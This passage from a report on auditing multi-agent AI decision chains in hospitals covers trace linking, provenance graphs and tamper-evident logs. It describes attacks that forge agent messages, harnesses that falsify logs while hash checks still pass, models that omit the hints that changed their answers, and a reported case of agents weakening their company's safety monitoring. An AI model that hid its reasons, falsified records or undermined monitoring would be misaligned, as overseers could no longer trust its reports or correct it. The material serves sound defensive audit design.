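A copy button or barcode that transfers the decision code along with the dose would fix this, as would a form on which the pharmacist selects the source. Both require software changes. The form would also take 50 minutes of staff time a day for 300 entries at ten seconds each, and hurried staff may pick whatever is at the top of the list. The hospital could instead match entries afterwards by patient, drug, dose and time. This takes none of the pharmacist's time, but the record should label each match as a guess.

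Agents can also communicate without sending each other anything. If D1 writes its summary into the chart and D2 opens the chart an hour later, no request passes between them, so there is no header to carry D1's code. The fix is to store the code with the summary and have the software that fetches the summary add D1 to D2's parents. Every place that agents write to, including any shared long-term memory, then needs a field for the code. The lists of parents will also grow, since an agent that loads forty notes from the chart could acquire forty parents, most of them irrelevant to its decision.

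An outside vendor's system may drop the `traceparent` header. Under W3C's processing rules, the next program that receives the request then creates a new trace-id. No error message appears, and the rest of the chain looks like a complete case that began there. Some vendors may restart the trace on purpose. W3C permits this to protect privacy, and it warns that outsiders could send forged trace-ids that make monitoring data unusable.

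The hospital can route all outside traffic through a gateway, a program that logs the chain identifier next to the vendor's job number and uses that number to reattach the identifier when the result comes back. The hospital has to build and maintain the gateway, and the vendor has to agree to return the job number. The hospital still can't see the steps inside the vendor's system unless the contract also requires records of them.

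Sampling can destroy a chain that every program passed on correctly. Recording everything is expensive on a busy website, so tracing systems often keep only a fraction of traces. One of W3C's examples is 1 in 100, chosen at random. For a hospital with 20 harmful chains a year, the chance of having kept none of them would be

$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

If five programs each kept a random half of their spans independently, only about 3% of chains would be complete. A more selective method waits until a request ends and keeps the trace if its duration or outcome was unusual. This works well for crashes and delays, but it could miss the discharge, which ended normally nine days before the bleed.

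The fix is to keep every decision record and sample only the technical detail around it. At 2 kilobytes per record, five records for each of 100 discharges a day would take about 1 megabyte a day. The charts and summaries that the records refer to need far more space, though the hospital already stores many of them.

When the patient returns on day 9, the hospital opens a new stay and a new chain. The new chain can have its own code, since reusing C-2081 would mix the emergency treatment with the earlier discharge. The hospital can then use the patient identifier to link it to any chain for the same patient that closed within, say, the previous 90 days. Many of these links will connect unrelated stays, since a patient who returns with a broken wrist gets one too. If the patient goes to a different hospital, the two hospitals need a reliable way to match patients and a legal basis for sharing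 the records.

### Linking records across a whole industry

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links order records across the US stock and options markets, at a far larger scale than any hospital would need. It collects records of what happens to each order, from the customer's broker through other firms to an exchange, so that regulators can reconstruct the order's history. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule requiring the CAT in 2012 and approved the plan for it in 2016.

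The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes CAT's "daisy chain" method, in which firms give orders their own codes and report the events, and a central repository links the codes and assigns a single CAT-Order-ID to the whole sequence. Firms therefore don't need to pass one code along. The identifier also has to cover orders that firms combine or split, which is the same problem as D3's two parents. The method works like a hospital's gateway repair, but on a national scale. People can rebuild a chain afterwards if the records on both sides of each handoff share a reference.

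The repository processed 154 trillion events in 2024 for $135 million in cloud fees, or about 88 cents per million events. The total cost has still been a problem. In 2016 the SEC expected the repository to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial budget for 2025 was about $249 million, which the exchanges later cut to $188 million.

Links between firms were unreliable at first. Days before the October 2020 deadline for linking stock orders routed between firms, Gresham, a software vendor, put error rates at around 10–12%. But the chief operating officer of FINRA CAT, which runs the system, said firms had brought their rates below 3% as the deadline approached, according to FTF News. The two figures may have covered different days or different errors.

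The industry aimed to link 95% of order life cycles before corrections and 98% after, according to A-Team Insight. The brokers' regulator FINRA also set maximum error rates in five categories, 5% before correction and 2% after, averaged over at least 180 days. FINRA concluded in a filing published on GovInfo that CAT met its accuracy standards. It retired its older audit trail in September 2021, according to the CAT NMS Plan (2024) progress report.

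Recent error rates are much lower. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gave rates of 0.4606% for equities and 0.1420% for options for March. FINRA CAT reported 0.1789% and 0.2010% for June, and 0.0904% and 0.0528% for July. Each rate is the total number of compliance errors by all firms divided by the number of records processed. These figures do not include a separate rate for links.

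A small error rate per link can still break many chains. The discharge chain has five links, so if they break independently, the earlier calculation for five agents applies to them too:

| Share of links intact | Share of five-link chains fully intact |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99.91% (if every equities error in July had been a broken link) | 99.5% |

A target of 98% would therefore leave one discharge in ten with a gap. Some gaps would do little harm. If D2's link to D1 failed, for example, the walk would still reach D1 through D3.

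Regular correction helps keep the audit trail usable. Firms receive a list of their unlinked records and have until 8 a.m. on the third business day after the trade to correct them. About six business days after the trade, FINRA's *CAT* report card compares the resulting records with a second set of trade reports. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* guidance recommends that firms check their reporting results every day, however low the error rate.

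A hospital could copy this with a nightly list of decisions whose parents have no record, so staff can fix the gaps while they still remember the cases. It could also compare the decision records with the pharmacy's orders and the clinic's bookings to find decisions that left no record at all, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

The comparison with finance has limits. The SEC requires brokers and exchanges to report, but AI vendors have no equivalent duty to send hospitals their decision records. A stock order has a fixed set of fields, whereas an agent's output may be a page of prose. CAT also records what happened to an order, but not the information that led someone to place it. A clinical chain needs that information because the important link in the discharge case connects a summary to a dose.

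CAT is still operating in 2026, but the SEC is reviewing it comprehensively and has been relaxing requirements to save money. An amendment it approved on 27 March gives regulators corrected and linked data six days after a trade instead of five, and lets them request a provisional version sooner. In January the SEC also ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, so linked orders no longer include those details.

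The exchanges wanted to stop rejoining late records. Over a year, only 0.82% of events had arrived late and 0.07% had needed reprocessing, though 0.07% of the 2024 volume would be more than 100 billion events. The SEC refused and now requires the operator to rejoin late records at least once a quarter, for trades from the previous three years, and to rebuild a period in full on request. Stopping completely would have saved only another $1.5 million to $2 million a year, and the SEC argued that even a small share of unlinked data can distort an analysis that depends on those records.

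The same argument applies more strongly to hospitals. Chains tend to break when someone retypes a dose, an outside vendor is involved or a patient is readmitted, and all three are common in complicated cases. The chains that end in harm may therefore be incomplete much more often than the average chain, so a hospital should measure broken links separately for readmitted patients.

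## What a link between two decisions shows and does not show

A reviewer can misread even an intact link. In the discharge chain, the software that delivered D1's summary to the dosing agent entered "D1" in D2's parents field. The entry shows only that the dosing agent received the summary. Someone investigating the bleed on day 9 may take it to mean that the summary led to the dose or justified it.

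### Four relations

People may read a link from D1 to D2 in any of four ways:

| Relation | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Came before | D1 finished before D2 began | Compare the times |
| Was available to | D2's agent received D1's output | Check what the software delivered |
| Influenced | D2 would have differed had D1 been different | Change D1's output, keep the rest the same and run D2 again |
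| Justified | D1's content is a good reason for D2 | Ask a qualified person to read both |

Influence is also called *dependence*. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so influence is a difference in probabilities, and detecting it takes repeated runs. A kidney result influences a dose if, with everything else unchanged,

$$P(\text{ordinary dose}\mid\text{result present})\neq P(\text{ordinary dose}\mid\text{result removed})$$

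Whether a decision is justified does not depend on what any agent read. For example, a guideline on kidney failure can justify a lower dose even if no agent read it.

In the original case, all four relations hold between D1 and D2, but the dose is still wrong. The summary came first, the dosing agent received it, and a summary that included the kidney result would presumably have led to a lower dose. The ordinary dose was also reasonable for the patient the summary described.

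Two variations on the case show that the relations are distinct. In the "ignored result" variation, the dosing agent receives the full chart, including the kidney result, but still sets the ordinary dose. In the "mistyped weight" variation, the agent receives only the summary, which omits the kidney result and gives the patient's weight as 48 kg instead of 84 kg. The agent lowers the dose because of the recorded weight, and the lower dose happens to suit the patient's kidneys.

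| Relation to the dose | Ignored result: the kidney result | Mistyped weight: the weight | Mistyped weight: the kidney result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced | No | Yes | No |
| Justified | No, it is a reason against the dose | Only if the weight were true | Yes |

When the agent ignores the result, the record looks better than in the original case because D2's inputs now include the chart. A reviewer might conclude that the agent considered the patient's kidneys and look for the fault elsewhere. Improving D1's summaries would not have helped this patient.

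In the case of the mistyped weight, the patient goes home on the right dose and nobody investigates. The next patient with a mistyped weight may have healthy kidneys and receive too little of the drug to prevent a clot. A hospital that examined only harmful cases would miss the first error and the chance to prevent the second.

### From "it was in the input" to "it was used"

For the ignored result, a reviewer's mistaken argument might run like this:

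1. The log lists version 212 of the chart among D2's inputs.
2. Version 212 contains the kidney result, so the result reached the model.
3. The result affected what the model wrote.
4. The effect extended to the dose.
5. Therefore the agent used the kidney result to set the dose.

The log establishes only step 1. Step 2 fails if the program shortened the chart to fit the model's limit or passed on only the passages a search had picked out. The hospital could check this by saving the exact text sent to the model. Step 3 fails if the model did not use the result. Step 4 can fail even when the agent's note mentions the kidneys, because the agent may still have chosen the dose it would have chosen without the result.

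Rerunning D2 without the laboratory result is a test of step 4, but it can also mislead. If a nurse's note repeats the result, deleting the laboratory entry may leave the dose unchanged even though the agent relied on the result. The test should therefore remove every copy. It should also include a run with a much worse result, since an agent may have considered a mildly abnormal one and rightly left the dose alone.

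The opposite inference is safer. If the kidney result was in none of D2's inputs, the agent almost certainly did not use it. The exceptions are routes that the log does not cover, such as a shared memory, and guesses from related facts, such as a drug that doctors prescribe for kidney disease. With a complete log,

$$\{\text{items that influenced D2}\}\subseteq\{\text{items that D2 received}\}$$

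The list of inputs is therefore better at ruling out causes than at finding them.

### When everything is a parent

The list rules out very little if each agent receives everything. Suppose that all the agents on a case share one long conversation, so that each receives every earlier output. A chain of *n* decisions then has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links. The discharge chain would have 10 links instead of 5, and a chain of 40 decisions would have 780. Walking back from the ending would return every earlier decision, which the reviewer could have found by sorting the records by time.

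An agent that loads many notes from the chart clutters its list in the same way.

It is better to let agents read widely and to record more detail about the few outputs that can do serious harm. Giving agents less to read would produce a tidier graph, but D2 had only one input in the original case, and that input lacked the one fact D2 needed. For a dose, the software could record where each number in the calculation came from, so that a reviewer could trace the 48 kg to the summary. This would still not reveal a value that the agent should have looked up but didn't.

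### A graph with nine kinds of link

*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and proposes a common graph for the provenance of an agent's run.

The decision record has one row for D2, but the graph has two nodes for it. One is the dosing run, which has an actor, a start and an end. The other is the dose, whose content a person can compare with other content. Wang and colleagues call the run an *execution unit* and the dose an *evidence unit*. Other nodes represent the actors, such as models, tools and people.

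Nine relations connect the nodes:

| Relation | Meaning | Example from a discharge | How to obtain the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a run | The dosing run received the summary | Log |
| Generate | A run produced an item | The dosing run produced the dose | Log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected summary replaced D1's | Log or inference |
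| Trigger | Without this, the run would not have happened | The approval set off the discharge | Log or inference |
| Depend-on | Without this, the run would have gone differently | The dosing run relied on the summary | Inference |
| Derive | One content is a transformation of another | The summary condenses the chart | Inference or the agent's statement |
| Support | The content is a good reason for a claim or step | The guideline backs a lower dose | Inference or the agent's statement |
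| Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | A note of "normal kidneys" and the kidney result | Inference or the agent's statement |
| Invalidate | Later evidence makes an earlier item unusable | A new kidney result cancels the approval | Inference or the agent's statement |

"Was available to" corresponds to Use, and "justified" corresponds to Support. Influence splits into Trigger, which concerns whether a run happened, and Depend-on, which concerns how it went. The graph has no relation for one node coming before another. Its nodes carry times, but Wang and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion from order alone.

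Logs, however detailed, cannot show whether one decision depended on another, because that is a question of what would have happened if the first decision had been different. For an agent that auditors must be able to check, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a fixed procedure for judging support.

D1's error is harder to locate because it is an omission. Wang and colleagues define an item as *omitted* if it was available but supports no claim in the answer. The kidney result meets this definition if the graph treats each chart entry as a separate item. Hundreds of entries that a good summary would leave out also meet it, so someone still has to decide which omissions matter.

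The full graph is the *process view*. The *evidence view* keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive relations and drops the other five. It also adds a "candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has judged whether the item supports the claim. In an example with 20 links, the evidence view keeps 7 and adds 4 candidates.

A pharmacist asking whether the dose was right for the patient needs the evidence view, while an engineer deciding which agent to repair needs the process view. In the case of the ignored kidney result, the evidence view could show that the result conflicts with the claim that the dose is safe, but only the process view could show that the dosing agent had received the result. Nobody can reconstruct the process from the evidence view, because runs that took quite different routes can share the same one.

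No one yet knows how accurate such graphs are. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that tests the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to final answers, changes in outside systems and repairs. They grouped the entries into six families, none of which earned the top rating for recovery from errors or for provenance relations. The top rating for provenance relations required correct answers for at least three of the nine relations. The catalogue had no independent second rater, and it is a curated selection, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside it.

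Building a benchmark is difficult because a single run may have several reasonable dependency graphs. Experts can disagree on whether an unneeded document counts as a dependency, or whether an agent acted on a new observation or on its earlier plan. The benchmark could accept any graph from an agreed set, or score each link by how many experts recorded it. It could also require the smallest graph that explains the output, but that would discard one of two sources when either would have been enough.

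### Provenance standards and health records

Much of this vocabulary comes from W3C PROV, a general provenance standard from 2013. Its three core classes are entities, such as the summary and the dose; activities, such as the dosing run; and agents, the software or people responsible. PROV has terms for recording that the dosing run used the summary and generated the dose.

Wang and colleagues take Use, Generate and Derive from PROV unchanged. They give Depend-on, Trigger, Update and Invalidate stricter meanings than the nearest PROV terms. Support and Contradict have no PROV equivalent, because PROV records how things came about and does not compare their content.

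Health record systems exchange data in FHIR, a format from the standards body HL7. FHIR's Provenance resource, which HL7 based on W3C PROV, is a record about another record, such as a prescription. It identifies the people, organisations or devices responsible for an activity and the entities used in it. For D2, it could point to the prescription, name the dosing agent as a device and list the summary as an entity.

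This resource is a sensible place to store "was available to" links, because other health record systems can read it. But it has no standard field for whether the prescription would have been different without the summary, or whether the summary justified the prescription. The hospital would have to keep those findings in its own decision records or add an extension to the resource.

### Links that the software observes

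*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that records links as the agents work. A developer adds a short marker to each tool and a wrapper around each call to a language model. These capture each tool's inputs and outputs and each call's prompt, reply and model settings, and store them in a graph that extends W3C PROV.

The test case came from a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model scores the options for the next one, and an agent chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one error could spread through a print with thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitates this process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They call the evaluation preliminary and report no accuracy figures.

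One of their queries is meant to show how an agent's decision influenced later activities. To do this, the software follows the "used" and "generated" links forwards. Since every choice is an input to the next, a query about layer 2 would return the choices for all later layers, including any that would have been the same whatever was chosen for layer 2, so the result is only an upper limit on the decision's influence. Another query, for the reasoning behind a decision, returns the model's reply. The software recorded that reply directly, but the reasons in it are still the model's own account.

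*TriAgent* (2026), a design for emergency triage, uses similar logging. Every call to a specialist module leaves a structured handoff record, so a reviewer can confirm that an allergy check ran. A language model judges how urgent the case is, but only to plan treatment, and a separate statistical classifier assigns the final urgency level. When the two agree, the order of the log entries might lead a reader to credit the language model with the final level.

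Observed links also stop where a case passes into an outside vendor's system.

### Links that the agent declares

An agent can name its own sources. This takes little extra work and, unlike a delivery log, can single out one chart entry among hundreds. However, the reasons an agent states may not be the ones that produced its answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. An honest account of those answers should have mentioned the hint, and 39.7% to 89.9% did, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

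When a hint invited the model to agree with someone else's answer, the model mentioned the hint in only 53.9% of cases. D3 is in a similar position, since it sees D2's dose before checking it. D3 might approve the dose because D2 proposed it and then cite the summary as its reason.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers, so a hospital that saves only the answers would lose many of the acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests also used hints planted in exam questions, which are unlike a patient's chart. Even so, the best model left out a known influence about one time in ten, so a stated reason is only a starting point for the reviewer's checks. If D2's note cites a weight of 48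 kg, for example, the reviewer can start by checking that weight.

### Links that someone infers afterwards

A model can read the records after the event and propose missing links, such as where one agent may have paraphrased another. These proposals need checking because a plausible link can be wrong. Reruns can test whether an influence was real, and clinicians can judge whether one decision justified another.

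Inference works badly when little of the record survives. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave two language models the combined text of four agents, without names, and asked which agent had written each part. The models assigned only 28% to 32% of the text correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

An alternative is to embed the provenance in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window of 64 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, along the text and calculates which key fits best. A change in the best-fitting key indicates where another agent took over. Across teams of four to six agents, this method matched 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the correct agent. Existing watermarks adapted to the same task reached 74% to 84%.

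Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and asked a model which agent was to blame. The model identified the right agent in at most 4.17% of cases without the embedded signal and in 21.5% to 24.5% with it. With the names left in, the same methods were right in 33% to 54% of cases.

The method recovers which agent wrote each passage and in what order, but not whether one agent relied on another. It requires every agent to cooperate, and rewriting weakens the signal. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered token accuracy by 5.6 points. In the discharge chain, the method could help identify D1's summary after someone had pasted it into a letter to the family doctor. It could do little to identify D2, because a dose is stated in a few words, too few to carry a reliable signal.

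### Labelling each link

Since a graph may mix all these kinds of evidence, each link needs a label that gives its meaning and its origin. Suppose that a review of the original case takes place on day 12. The hospital could then hold these entries about D2:

| From | To | Claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Dosing run | The agent received it | Delivery log, 09:04 |
| Summary | Dose | The agent cited it as the reason | The agent's own note |
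| Summary | Dosing run | The dose falls when the summary includes the kidney result | Ten reruns, day 12 |
| Kidney result | Dose | It is a reason against this dose | A pharmacist's judgment, day 12 |

Software can add the delivery entry and the agent's own note in every case. The reruns and the pharmacist's judgment take time and money, so the hospital would probably reserve them for chains under review.

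## Keeping a record that can be trusted

When the hospital reviews the bleed, its firmest evidence about D2 is the delivery log, which shows that the dosing agent received the summary at 09:04. That evidence is worth little if another program could have written the entry, if someone edited it on day 10, or if the agent also received a second document that the log omits. A trustworthy record has four properties:

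| Property | Meaning | How the discharge record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every decision and handoff has an entry | The dosing agent also read an old note, and no entry mentions it |
| Correctly attributed | Each entry names the agent or person that acted | An approval has the checking agent's name on it, but the dosing agent sent it |
| Unaltered | The entry reads as it did when the software wrote it | After the bleed, someone changes the chart version listed for D1 |
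| Available | A reviewer can get the entry when the need arises | A vendor deletes its logs before the patient returns |

Credentials and signatures protect a record's attribution, while append-only storage and hash chains protect it against later changes. None of these makes the record complete or keeps it available.

### Who made the entry

A *credential* is a secret that a program presents to prove which program it is. If agents have no credentials of their own, whoever keeps the record has to rely on the sender's name written in each message.

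Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested how wrong such a record can be. They had built Connexin, a system for clinical research in which each agent runs in its own container, a closed-off part of a computer, on its own network. All messages pass through a relay, which checks whether the sender may send that kind of message to that receiver and records its decision in a ledger. Connexin had passed its own checks. They then ran twelve attacks, 100 times each, assuming that an attacker controlled one of the system's two agents.

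| Requirement | Meaning | Successful attacks, original relay | Successful attacks, hardened relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | An agent acts only within its role | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Attribution | Every action can be traced to the agent that took it | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Non-interference | No agent can read or alter another's work | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Protected oversight | Agents cannot read the ledger or reach outside systems directly | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

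One attribution attack, sending a message without a credential, did not apply to the original relay because it used no credentials.

The original ledger recorded all 100 forged messages as genuine ones from the agent the attacker was impersonating. It recorded nothing when the attacker read messages meant for another component. When the attacker marked those messages as handled, so that the intended receiver would never process them, the ledger recorded ordinary acknowledgements. If someone forged an approval in the discharge chain, a ledger like this would lead reviewers to the checking agent, and engineers might spend weeks repairing a model that had not sent the approval.

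The hardened relay gives each agent its own credential and uses it to identify the sender. It also rejects repeated requests, lets only the owner of a mailbox read or clear it, reserves the ledger for the operator and cuts the agents off from the internet. The change to the relay took about 80 lines of code. The relay logged each refused request with both the claimed identity and the real one, or marked the sender as unauthenticated if there was no credential.

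For small messages, the hardened relay added a median of 0.53 milliseconds per handoff over sending the message directly, up from 0.29 with the original relay. Both delays are tiny compared with the one caused by agents checking their mailboxes only twice a second, which brought the median delivery time to about 265 milliseconds.

The hardened relay's perfect score over 1,200 attempts is evidence about only twelve attacks, because repeating a scripted attack against a fixed rule mostly produces the same result. The team also designed the fixes for the requirements that those attacks tested. The test used only two agents and no language model. The original relay's failures are more informative because they show that a system can keep its agents apart, pass its own tests and still produce a false record.

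Connexin's credentials can also be stolen by anyone who can read the relay's traffic. A *digital signature* avoids this. The agent's software holds a private key and uses it to compute a code from each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that code, even years later, and the check fails if a single character of the message has changed. But a signature only identifies the signer, so D1's summary could have a valid signature and still omit the kidney result.

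### Whether anyone has changed it

*Append-only* storage accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. To correct a mistake, staff add an entry that refers to the earlier one. Someone with full control of the computer may still be able to replace the files, and a hash chain is meant to expose such a replacement.

A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a text of any length. SHA-256, a widely used method, always gives the same 64 characters for the same text, and nobody has found two texts that share a code. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

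$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add a number that stands for the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Suppose that D2 set a dose of 20 mg:

| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 read chart version 212 | 212 | 0 | 7 × 0 + 212 = 212 | 212 |
| D2 set 20 mg | 20 | 212 | 7 × 212 + 20 = 1,504 | 504 |
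| D3 approved | 1 | 504 | 7 × 504 + 1 = 3,529 | 529 |

After the bleed, someone changes the 20 to 15. The second calculation now gives 499, which does not match the stored 504. If the forger replaces 504 with 499, the third calculation gives 494 and no longer matches 529. (The toy method is easy to fool, since a dose of 1,020 mg would also give 504. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is beyond any known method.)

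The forger can also replace the last hash, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The hospital should therefore deposit its latest hash with an outside party, perhaps every night. If that party holds 529 and the hospital's chain now ends in 494, someone has rewritten the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes systems that deposit hashes on a blockchain, but an external auditor could hold them instead. A change made before the nightly deposit would go undetected.

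A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, defines a format for agents' audit records that combines SHA-256 chaining with optional signatures. *AUDITA* (2026) points out that the format assumes a single writer and has no fields for lineage, so a hospital would have to add its own parent links. Tamper-evident records still seem uncommon, as Wang and colleagues found little reporting of them in the 71 works they surveyed.

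### What a hash chain cannot show

Suppose that D2 set 20 mg but the software recorded 15 mg from the start. The hashes are 212, 499 and 494. The outside party receives 494, and every later check succeeds because hashing can't detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

The hashes also don't reveal an entry that was never recorded. If the software never records D2, the hash for D3 is 485, which is just as valid. The nightly list of missing parents would expose this gap, but it would not expose a missing D5, because no later decision points to D5.

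In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a real coding agent. The software that runs an agent, called a *harness*, usually also writes the agent's log. The team added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify the log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. The team also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

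Logs can lose content without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, an unmodified SWE-agent lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, yet the records looked complete. But only 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

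Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether the records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

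*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that leaving an action out of the record changes neither the signed entries nor the deposited hashes, so the record still verifies. One authenticated entry can prove that an agent broke a rule, but no number of entries from the audited party can prove that it never did. Proving that requires independent records that would have shown a violation.

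An agent may also interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The recorder should therefore run outside the agent and its harness, where neither can change it.

Dai and colleagues built such a recorder. It keeps its own ledger at two points that a harness cannot avoid, where the harness calls the model and where it acts on other systems. Comparing this ledger with the harness's log shows omissions, which are only in the ledger, and fabrications, which are only in the log. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. All the tasks were in software, where one test environment could observe everything.

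For the discharge, the exact text sent to each model and the pharmacy's orders could serve as the ledger. If D2's record shows 15 mg and the order shows 20 mg, staff could discover the mismatch the same night. The comparison would not reveal D1's error, because the log and the ledger would both contain the same summary, which omitted the kidney result.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act has specific logging rules for systems that it classes as high-risk:

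| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it | Make the system able to record events automatically | The system's lifetime, for the ability to record |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | The deployer, such as a hospital | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

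The European Commission's *Article 12* page ties the required traceability to the system's intended purpose. Records must also be kept for as long as suits that purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can change this period, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same six-month minimum for deployers.

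None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include emergency triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices according to the National Law Review, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A hospital could therefore buy a dosing agent in 2029 that is exempt from the logging requirement, if the vendor first sold that version in 2028 before the relevant date.

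The rules for medical devices may change again. The 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety law gives equal protection. In September, Germany's TÜV association of testing bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a planned reform of device law could remove medical devices from the AI Act.

The act would probably cover only part of the discharge chain. The dosing agent probably counts as a medical device, but the scheduling agent may fall under an exclusion for convenience and automation. That exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health, and a follow-up date six weeks away might endanger this patient. A hospital that logs only what the act requires could have a good record of D2 and none of D5.

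A log that complies with Article 12 may also omit much of what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The decision record's human approval field partly fills this gap by recording what the approver saw.

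The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has long required hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It also requires them to keep certain documentation for six years, but sets no separate period for the activity logs. These logs typically show who opened or changed a patient's record, so a hospital could comply fully and still not know which summary the dosing agent used.

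The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists logging and monitoring of actions, decisions and interactions among an agent's core components. It also recommends identity management and access controls to make actions traceable, and a clear division of responsibilities with outside vendors. The framework describes something closer to a decision record than the American rule does, but it is voluntary.

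### How long to keep the record

Six months is ample for a bleed on day 9. It is far too short for an agent that summarises scans and omits a small lung nodule. Suppose that harm from such omissions comes to light at a constant rate, after 18 months on average. If the hospital deletes its logs after *t* months, the share of harm that appears too late for a review is

$$e^{-t/18}$$

That is 72% with six months of logs and about 2% with six years.

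Storage is a minor obstacle. A hundred discharges a day produce a megabyte of decision records, which adds up to about 2.2 gigabytes in six years. Saving the exact text sent to the model, at an assumed 200 kilobytes per decision, would add about 220 gigabytes over the same period, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Privacy is a harder problem because a complete chain gathers a patient's diagnoses, drugs and appointments in one place, which helps reviewers but also makes the record worth stealing. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and that law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems.

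One compromise is to keep each chain's codes, parent links, versions and times for years, and to delete the saved texts sooner. The remaining record is still personal data if the hospital can connect it to a patient, but it reveals much less. It would still let the hospital find everyone whose summary came from a faulty version of the intake agent.

Deletion conflicts with hash chaining, because removing an entry breaks every check after it. Storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain solves this, since a reviewer can still verify the chain after the text is deleted. But if the text is short, such as a dose, anyone could work out what it said by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, store that number with the text, and delete both together.

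When a patient comes to harm, the hospital should suspend deletion for that chain. It also needs to keep a random sample of uneventful chains in full. Otherwise, the only texts left at review would be from cases that went wrong, and reviewers could not tell whether summaries in ordinary cases omitted kidney results just as often.

### When several vendors hold the chain

Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a party's control. If one vendor runs D1 and another runs D2, each may keep its own log for six months, while the hospital holds neither. All three can comply even if no one can reconstruct the decision chain. The vendors may also use different codes and clocks, and drop the headers that link their records.

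Anita Srinivasan describes the legal consequences in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused harm autonomously. But the law does not settle which of three companies is responsible when their agents cause harm together. Without a record of what passed between the agents, an injured patient can hardly show whose agent was at fault, and a court has little basis for dividing the blame.

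She proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, which company developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. Existing protocols do not fully meet this requirement. Alzahrani and Alaskar cite a security analysis which found that the A2A protocol establishes identity for each connection but does not carry it through further delegations. An agent at the end of a chain may therefore be able to identify only its immediate neighbour.

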